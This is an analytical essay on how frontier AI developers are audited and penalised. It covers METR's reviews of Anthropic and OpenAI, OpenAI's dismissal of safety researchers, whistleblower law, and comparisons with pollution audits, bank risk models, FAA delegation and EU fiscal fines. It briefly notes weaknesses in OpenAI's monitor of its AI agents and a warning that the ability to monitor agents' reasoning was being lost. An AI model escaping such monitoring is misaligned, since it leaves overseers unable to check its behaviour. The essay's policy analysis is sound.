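Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would interest competitors. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell which passages it removed for safety and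 which to protect its business.

METR's past reviews of Anthropic offer some evidence of how the company responds to criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed. METR then reviewed the August report, along with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The May criticism was evidently not enough to make the next public report accurate.

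OpenAI's response to a different review is more encouraging. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. In October OpenAI said it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It may have planned this already. Even if the review prompted the change, a developer has its own good reasons to fix a faulty monitor. It has less reason to admit that a model is more dangerous than it had said, because that could mean delaying the model.

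### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs the developer's employees to speak to it. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation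 of leaking trade secrets, which he denies doing.

In a joint letter, the three said they had worked within the norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the letter described and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It did not publish details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

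Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. A company must be able to punish real leaks, and staff who talk to evaluators every day have many opportunities to leak. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to drop METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Still, employees who don't know which conversation got their colleagues fired may say as little as possible. Apollo's agreement could make them more cautious, because if someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

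The law offers these employees little protection. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against some staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The final text covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and protects their reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem. A safety researcher might well qualify, but the act does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients.

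Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because a law required it to.

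The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats asked Altman directly at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

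### What a watchdog needs

A watchdog needs guaranteed access, freedom to publish, secure funding, and someone with power who is obliged to respond. EU law entitles fiscal councils to most of these. METR has funding for now, and it has good access and publication terms at Anthropic, but those terms depend on Anthropic's agreement. A law could turn them into legal rights and extend protection from retaliation to staff who speak to a recognised evaluator.

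The largest gap is the lack of a duty to respond. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic decides whether she is right. McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy, but he had no binding deadline. Under a comply-or-explain rule like the one for EU governments, a developer would have to respond publicly by 5 January to a report published on 5 November. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 14 days to answer its verifier.

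Anthropic could give that answer without publishing its trade secrets if a public authority were entitled to read the unredacted report. thezvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the report. Somebody with the power to act could then check METR's conclusions.

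## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

METR charges AI developers nothing, but most auditors are paid by the companies they check. Under the White House Accord, each signatory will also hire its own external auditor. Evidence from other industries suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India.

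### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a certified auditor, who should visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report the results to the state regulator. An audit firm may not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for a false report.

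*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories' pollution audit reports were nearly worthless. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors had evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator believed the reports were inaccurate and gave them only a cursory review.

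The researchers and the regulator took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
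4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of these factories too, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

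Where factories chose the auditor, 93% of the reports put soot and dust from the boilers within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% of the factories they checked were over it. The auditors' results were also suspiciously similar, with 73% of their readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

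The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them, so the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from more honest firms volunteering for the experiment. Some auditors still cheated. Under the new rules, 39% of soot and dust readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

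About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group explain part of the gap, which shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations if one caps the top 1% of readings.

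The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits made detection more likely for every factory, but only the worst polluters were likely to face these penalties if caught.

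### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass part of it back to the factory. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old fee could not afford to take the samples.

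Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The comparison group showed no jump. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300. They warned that the results might weaken after two years if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The experiment offers little support for an AI law that would create a central pool but let developers keep choosing their auditors.

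### Chemical companies without outside checks

The American chemical industry first tried to manage without outside checkers. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion of the whole industry fell. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and ten years after the launch the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

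*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions that American factories report to the government, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for each factory's size and type of production. Members improved no faster than non-members between 1990 and 1996. In two of the four statistical models they improved more slowly, and in the other two the difference could have been due to chance.

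Companies that polluted more than similar businesses were also more likely to belong to the programme. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention towards companies outside it. If so, membership gave the heavier polluters some protection from scrutiny.

The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier, and the researchers did not measure accidents or worker safety. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, so members were making progress, but there is no sign that the programme sped them up.

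By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry response in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described compulsory compliance and auditing as features of Responsible Care. Andrew King, who co-wrote the study, reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. The study's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether the new checks reduced pollution.

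AI developers' safety frameworks resemble the early version of Responsible Care, because each company chooses its own targets and does most of the assessment itself.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

A regulator can also let companies do the measuring after approving their methods, as bank supervisors have done. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve each model and often delayed approval until they had more data.

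*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares different German banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so the estimate could affect one bank's capital requirement but not another's. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were typically 22% to 29% lower. If one bank's estimate didn't affect its requirement and was 1%, the estimate from a bank whose requirement did depend on it would be about 0.7% to 0.8%.

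The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, so they apparently knew the loans were riskier than their models implied. The underestimates were also larger at banks that were short of capital. Behn and colleagues calculated that if supervisors had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

The banks' models did worst on loans issued after the reform, so the banks had not simply lowered their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new system. This is possibly because loans looked more profitable when the models underestimated their risk, so banks made more such loans. A safety test for AI models could fail in the same way without anyone falsifying a result. If a developer keeps adjusting its models until they pass an approved test, it may end up with models whose dangers the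 test doesn't detect.

The next version of the banking rules, Basel III, still let banks use their own risk models but added corrections. One is a floor, which will eventually stop a bank from using its models to cut its total risk figure below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. The AI equivalent would be a minimum set of safeguards that a developer had to keep however well its model scored on the developer's own tests.

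### Boeing employees as the government's inspectors

Dario Amodei's example of a good regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), relies on employees of the companies it regulates. Congress encouraged it to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. For example, a unit inside Boeing approves some of the company's work on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing pays the unit's staff.

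Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, because of a flawed automatic flight control system called MCAS. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. But the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, and it had poorly supervised the Boeing unit to which it had delegated certification work. Relying on Boeing's expertise had weakened the FAA's ability to tell when Boeing was wrong.

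Congress kept the delegation system but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The law also authorised more than $75 million to strengthen the FAA's own technical staff. It stops the FAA from delegating the review of key safety design features, according to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*.

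The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* includes a policy, added in 2022, that lets delegated employees speak freely to FAA officials at any time and requires manufacturers to investigate and report any alleged interference.

The FAA also took over the last step in production, issuing the certificate that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), the inspector general criticised the agency for having no criteria for returning delegated authority to Boeing. In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began taking turns, week by week, to issue the certificates. The FAA saw comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 it gave the job back to Boeing for both aircraft (FAA, 2026).

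The alternating weeks worked somewhat like the back-checks in Gujarat, because if Boeing's inspectors had been lenient, they would have reported fewer faults than the FAA's. But Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The comparison also covered only the final inspection, whereas the MCAS flaw was in the design.

Public inspectors did not solve the problem either. The FAA itself was issuing the certificates for all new 737 MAX aircraft when a panel blew out of one in flight in January 2024. Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts, and the cabin lining hid the fact that they were missing. An enforcer that inspects only the finished product can miss a fault that arose much earlier, whoever pays its staff.

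### What an AI audit can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice |
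| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All this, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

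METR's embedded arrangement at Anthropic, which began in October, looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But in January, most outside assessments fell short of AAL-1 because they relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers gave deeper access, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Developers could also influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

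An assessment can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and each conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. They also want audits to cover how a company makes safety decisions and protects its systems, including models it uses only internally.

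The levels describe how much an auditor can find out, but an auditor with excellent access may still soften its report. Gujarat's auditors could take samples inside the factories and still reported false readings. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might expect to do much of the auditing.

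They also discuss the risks of having the audited company pay its auditor, and say that alternatives that make auditors less dependent on their clients should be "urgently explored".

### Four ways to choose and pay an auditor

The main options have different costs when only a few organisations can do the work:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main cost when few bodies have the skill |
|---|---|---|
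| The developer chooses and pays | It can pick an auditor that knows its systems | Each client supplies a large share of an auditor's income |
| A regulator assigns auditors at random | The developer cannot shop for a lenient one | There may be only one or two suitable candidates, and each must learn the company's systems |
| A levy on developers funds a pool | No developer controls an auditor's fee | The money cannot quickly create more experts |
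| Public staff do the audits | The auditor needs no business from developers | Government competes with developers for the same people |

Suppose four auditors share twelve developers equally. If developers choose their own auditors, a strict auditor that loses one client loses a third of its business. A well-known auditor also has a reputation to protect, and Duflo and colleagues accept that this can do more to keep auditors honest in a market with few of them. But they argue that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without public oversight. They cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

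Random assignment removes most of that pressure, but with four auditors it may not be very random. If one has advised the developer and another has just hired several of its former staff, only two remain to choose from. A new auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems. If that takes three months, it uses a quarter of a one-year assignment but only a twelfth of a three-year one. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits, although these give auditor and client more time to become friendly. Rotating auditors between rival developers also exposes trade secrets to more people.

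Developers could afford a levy. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns $1 million a year, so a team of 20 would cost $20 million a year. The largest developers covered by the FRONTIER Act spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the team would cost each of them at most 0.6% of that. But twelve such teams would need 240 specialists, and the EU's AI Office had only 38 people working on AI safety in July. A levy-funded pool could pay market salaries, but at first it would mostly hire people away from developers and existing evaluators.

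A public agency would face the same recruitment problem while offering lower salaries, and its staff would answer to politicians who may want to protect or punish a particular company. Public staff may be more useful for checking the auditors, because a few strong engineers could repeat the most important tests without auditing every developer from scratch.

Back-checkers would have to repeat almost every major AI audit, far more than the 20% rate used for factories in Gujarat. At that rate, an auditor who faked the results at 15 factories had a 96% chance of at least one being back-checked. An AI auditor might issue only one major report a year, so it could soften that report and have an 80% chance that nobody would check it.

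An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy in AI audits. Two teams testing the same factory's waste water should get similar numbers, but two competent teams testing whether a model can help build a weapon may honestly disagree. A bonus for matching a second team's result could lead auditors to predict the usual answer and leave out an unusual finding. It would be safer to pay a fixed fee and penalise only results that the auditor invented, hid or could not support with records.

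The most promising design for a small market combines these arrangements. A regulator would assign an auditor from a list of qualified bodies for about three years, a levy would fund the auditor's fixed fee, and public engineers would repeat the decisive tests. If the list were too short for a real choice, the regulator could assign a joint team from two organisations, so that a developer would have to influence both. Joint teams would need more of the scarce experts, so it would make sense to start with the few developers with the most capable models.

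## Which penalties are actually used

A better audit makes it more likely that someone will discover a breach, but discovery alone costs the rule-breaker little. Leaving reputation aside, a penalty deters a breach only if

p × S > G

where G is the gain from the breach and, as before, p is the chance of punishment and S is the penalty. If p is small, the obvious remedy is to make S enormous. When a breach is worth €100 million and the enforcer punishes one in ten, a fine of just over €1 billion should be enough.

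### When a larger penalty deters less

This remedy works only if p stays the same when S rises. But p depends on whether the enforcer acts on what it finds, and enforcers become reluctant to act when a penalty would do a lot of damage. A huge fine also gives the accused more reason to fight it in court for years.

Suppose an enforcer discovers half of all breaches and would impose a €300 million fine in 80% of those cases, but a €10 billion fine in only 1%. The expected penalty is €120 million with the smaller fine and €50 million with the larger one, so only the smaller fine deters a breach worth €100 million to the developer.

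Something similar happened under the EU's Stability and Growth Pact. *Enforcement of Fiscal Rules* (Larch, Busse and Jankovics, 2021) reports that people increasingly saw the pact's financial sanctions as a "nuclear bomb without real deterrence effect". Sanctions usually become possible when a country is already in economic trouble, which is when other governments are least willing to punish it.

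### How the Pact's fines shrank

The original scale of penalties is in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997). A euro government that ignored a formal notice would first have to hand over a deposit. This had a fixed part of 0.2% of GDP and a variable part, equal to a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded 3%. For a deficit of 5% of GDP, the calculation is:

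0.2% + (5% − 3%) ÷ 10 = 0.4% of GDP

No single deposit could exceed 0.5% of GDP, a cap that a deficit of 6% would reach.

For an economy of €2 trillion, a little smaller than Germany's in 2003, a deposit of 0.4% of GDP would be €8 billion. The deposit earned no interest, so a government borrowing at 4% would lose about €640 million over two years. If it had still not corrected its deficit by then, ministers would normally turn the deposit into a fine, and the government would lose the whole €8 billion. The money would go to euro governments without excessive deficits, which gave them a small financial reason to vote for sanctions, but no case ever reached that stage.

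*Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) added penalties at earlier stages, each set at 0.2% of GDP. A eurozone government that ignored a warning could have to lodge an interest-bearing deposit even if its deficit was below 3%. If ministers later found that its deficit was excessive, the deposit would stop earning interest. If they then found that the government had not taken effective action, the deposit would become a fine. Under the reverse majority vote, each penalty took effect unless ministers rejected it within ten days.

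In 2024 governments cut the fines sharply. The current text of the 1997 regulation, published by the Council of the European Union, caps the fine for ignoring a formal notice at 0.05% of GDP every six months. The table applies the three scales to an economy of €1 trillion with a 5% deficit.

| Year of the rule | Trigger | Penalty | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Ignoring a formal notice | Deposit of 0.4% of GDP | €4 billion |
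| 2011 | No effective action | Fine of 0.2% of GDP | €2 billion |
| 2024 | Ignoring a formal notice | Fine of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months | Up to €500 million each time |

Bulgaria's possible fine of 0.02% of GDP is smaller still, because its case is at the earlier stage.

The new fines continue until ministers decide that the government has acted. A government that refused to act for four years could pay as much as the 1997 deposit, but ministers would never have to approve the whole amount at once. *Five proposals for enforceable EU fiscal rules* argues that this probably won't make ministers more willing to impose fines, because a small fine is as politically damaging as a large one. The Bulgarian case will be an early test of that view.

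Any fine for overspending moves a government further from the limit it has missed. If a government with a 5% deficit pays a fine of 0.4% of GDP and changes nothing else, its deficit becomes 5.4%. To avoid that, it has to raise taxes or cut spending, possibly in the middle of a recession. A fine would do less harm during a boom, but most governments are under the 3% limit then. The original deposit partly solved this problem, because a government that corrected its deficit in time would get the money back.

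### Two fines for false figures

EU ministers have fined governments for misreporting their finances. A 2011 regulation lets them fine a euro government up to 0.2% of its GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence. The Commission investigates first and can inspect the accounts of any public body, including regional and local ones.

Spain was the first country to pay such a fine. The Council of the European Union's *Decision 2015/1289* (2015) blames the Valencia region's audit office for serious negligence over health spending that the region had not recorded. As a result, Spain sent the EU false deficit figures in March 2012 and later had to raise its reported spending by €1.893 billion. The starting point for the fine was 5% of that revision, or €94.65 million. The final fine, announced in July 2015, was a fifth of that, €18.93 million (Council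 of the European Union, 2015). Spain had cooperated with the investigation and corrected its figures in 2012, according to The Accountant's *EU fines Spain over misrepresentation of public sector accounting*. Spain asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the fine, but lost in 2017.

Austria's case began in the state of Salzburg, where the budget unit had hidden financial transactions, including losses on derivatives. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018) finds three state bodies seriously negligent for lacking proper controls. It also criticises the national statistics office, which knew by December 2012 that Salzburg's accounts might be false but did not tell the EU until October 2013. Austria had to revise its debt by €1.192 billion, so the starting point for the fine was €59.6 million. The Commission recommended half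 of that, and ministers cut the recommended amount by a tenth, to €26.82 million.

The reverse majority vote does not apply to false reporting, so these fines could pass only if ministers voted for them, which they did twice. Ministers have never fined a government for its deficit, even though the reverse majority vote was designed to make that easy. They are probably more willing to punish false reporting than a deficit.

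The facts were clearer because Spain and Austria had both replaced their original figures, and nobody had to predict how spending cuts would affect growth. The Commission still had to judge whether the negligence was serious, but that is a narrower question than whether a government has done enough in a recession.

Both fines were also too small to damage the economy. Spain's was about 1% of the legal maximum and Austria's about 4%. Regional bodies were at fault in both cases, so a finance minister could vote for a fine without accusing a colleague of lying, and the national government could pay it without giving up any policy.

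Two cases are too few to tell which of these reasons mattered most, or whether ministers would fine a large country whose own finance ministry had falsified the figures. Greece misreported its deficit on a much larger scale before its debt crisis, but the EU had no power to fine it for that at the time.

### Withheld funds and higher borrowing costs

The EU can also hold back money it would otherwise pay. In March 2012 ministers suspended €495 million of development funds due to Hungary in 2013, about 0.5% of its GDP, because it had not corrected its excessive deficit. Hungary announced further budget measures, and ministers lifted the suspension in June, before Hungary had lost any money.

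This is the best evidence that a financial sanction under the Pact can work. The threat was large and had a set date, and Hungary could end it by complying. But the cost would have fallen mainly on the towns and companies waiting for the money, and the threat works only on countries that receive a lot of EU funds, unlike France and Germany, which pay in more than they get back. Ministers were also more lenient with Spain, whose deficit target they relaxed in the same week. In 2016, when Spain's and Portugal's fines were set at zero, the Commission also considered suspending some of their funds but eventually dropped the idea.

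The Centre for European Reform proposes setting aside part of the EU budget to reward highly indebted countries that keep their finances sustainable. An enforcer may find it easier to withhold a bonus than to impose a fine, although a government that was counting on the bonus will object just as strongly.

Lenders can punish a government without any vote. In 2018, while Italy argued with the Commission over its budget, the gap between Italian and German ten-year interest rates rose from about 1.3 percentage points in spring to more than 3 in autumn, though investors were also worried about the new government's attitude to the euro. If a government sells €400 billion of bonds in a year, one extra percentage point of interest costs it €4 billion a year until it repays them. A one-time fine of 0.2% of GDP would have cost Italy about €3.5 billion.

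However, lenders care about getting their money back, not about EU rules. Bulgaria's debt is only about 30% of GDP, so it can break its spending limit without alarming them much. Lenders can also react very late. Until 2008 Greece paid only slightly more than Germany to borrow, but by 2010 lenders were so frightened that Greece needed a rescue. Investors may discipline AI developers even less. Lenders lose money when a government borrows too much, whereas a developer's shareholders may profit from a reckless release as long as nothing goes wrong.

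### Automatic corrections that somebody has to start

Another approach is to set the consequences in advance, so that enforcement depends less on anyone's willingness to act. Reuter (2019), as summarised by Larch and colleagues, studied compliance with national budget rules between 1995 and 2015. He found that governments were not significantly more likely to comply with rules that had pre-set steps for a breach. He attributed this to governments not enforcing those steps systematically.

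Later experience supports him. In a 2012 treaty, the Fiscal Compact, 22 EU countries promised to create "correction mechanisms", which would automatically start budget measures when a government strayed too far from its target. Larch and colleagues surveyed those countries' fiscal councils in 2021 and found only four occasions when a council had called for a correction after a breach. France ignored the call in 2014 and Slovakia did so in 2016. Estonia and Slovakia began corrections in late 2019, but the pandemic interrupted both.

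In most of the 22 countries, the automatic mechanism took effect only after a formal decision by the EU. Since the treaty took effect, the EU had made that decision about only one of them, Romania. Larch and colleagues found better compliance in countries with better-designed mechanisms, but those countries also tended to have more efficient governments. An automatic penalty needs an automatic trigger, such as a missed filing date, and few breaches of an AI safety framework are that simple.

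### What the AI laws allow

The penalties for AI developers differ greatly in size. Under the EU AI Act's fining rules, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

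The Commission can impose a fine of this size for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act. The same maximum applies if a developer:

- refuses a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- denies access to a model that the AI Office wants to evaluate;
- ignores a demand to comply, reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

Using one maximum for all of these is sensible. If the penalty for withholding documents were much lower, a developer with something serious to hide could save money by withholding them. The pattern of the Pact's fines also suggests that the Commission may find a misleading answer easier to punish than an unsafe model, because it would have to prove that the answer was wrong and at least careless, but not that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. The developer can respond before any decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can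 cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whether the violation is a false statement, an unreported incident, a missing document or a breach of the developer's own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The act's definition of a catastrophe includes an incident that causes more than $1 billion of property damage, so the maximum penalty for a violation is less than a thousandth of the damage the act is meant to prevent.

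The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement, or includes false information in it, can also be charged $1,000 a day. The state's Attorney General can seek the larger penalties for a missing statement too, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

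Legislators in both states had considered much higher maximum penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York cut its caps from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An earlier California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, linked the penalty to the cost of the computing power used for training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

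In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion gains $100 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests in its framework. There is a 20% chance that an enforcer discovers this and imposes the maximum penalty for one violation.

| | Fine of 3% of turnover | Fixed cap of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $600 million | $1 million |
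| Expected penalty | $120 million | $200,000 |
| Chance of punishment needed to deter | About 17% | Even certainty is not enough |

California's cap applies to each violation, and the act does not specify how to count them. But in this example, a court would have to find more than 500 violations before the expected penalty exceeded the gain. The cap of $10 million would not have been enough either. A fixed cap can still deter small breaches, such as a late report, which gain the developer almost nothing.

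The European fine is just large enough to deter the breach in the example. If the threat of American tariffs reduced the chance of punishment from 20% to 15%, the expected penalty would fall to $90 million and the breach would be profitable. The same would happen if the Commission regularly imposed much less than the maximum, as ministers did with Spain and Austria.

### Penalties other than fines

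Suspending a model cuts off the income the breach was meant to produce, so the penalty grows with the model's success. But it also harms customers who rely on the model, which makes an enforcer less willing to act. The US government did force Anthropic's two newest models offline in June 2026, but it cited national security and relented within three weeks. An enforcer would probably be more willing to use a narrower suspension, such as a ban on new customers or on the capability that caused concern.

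Delaying the developer's next model does less harm to outsiders, because nobody depends on that model yet. Most of the harm falls on the developer, though future customers wait a little longer. A delay also takes back the time that the developer gained by cutting corners. If skipping tests saves 30 days and the chance of punishment is 25%, the delay has to be longer than 120 days to deter developers from skipping them. A delay looks like the most usable of the heavy penalties, but the developer could keep using the new model internally, and a delay imposed by one country would help competitors elsewhere.

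Governments can also stop buying from a developer. The California court's finding of retaliation against Anthropic suggests that the danger is enforcers using this penalty too eagerly. A law could allow exclusion only after a court or independent panel had found a breach. Exclusion hurts both the developer and the agencies that lose a useful tool. Like withholding EU funds, it has little effect when the target gets most of its money elsewhere.

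Personal liability penalises the executives who made the decision, and they cannot pass the penalty on to shareholders unless the company or an insurer pays it. None of the AI penalties described above applies to executives personally. Under American accounting law, by comparison, chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Prosecutors have rarely brought this charge. The first chief executive to face it, Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005.

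Proving that an executive knew a model was unsafe would be hard, because experts disagree about what counts as safe. A prosecutor would have a better chance of proving a plain falsehood, such as a signed statement that the company had run a test when it had not. Extending liability beyond such falsehoods might encourage executives to avoid hearing about problems and staff to stop putting concerns in writing.

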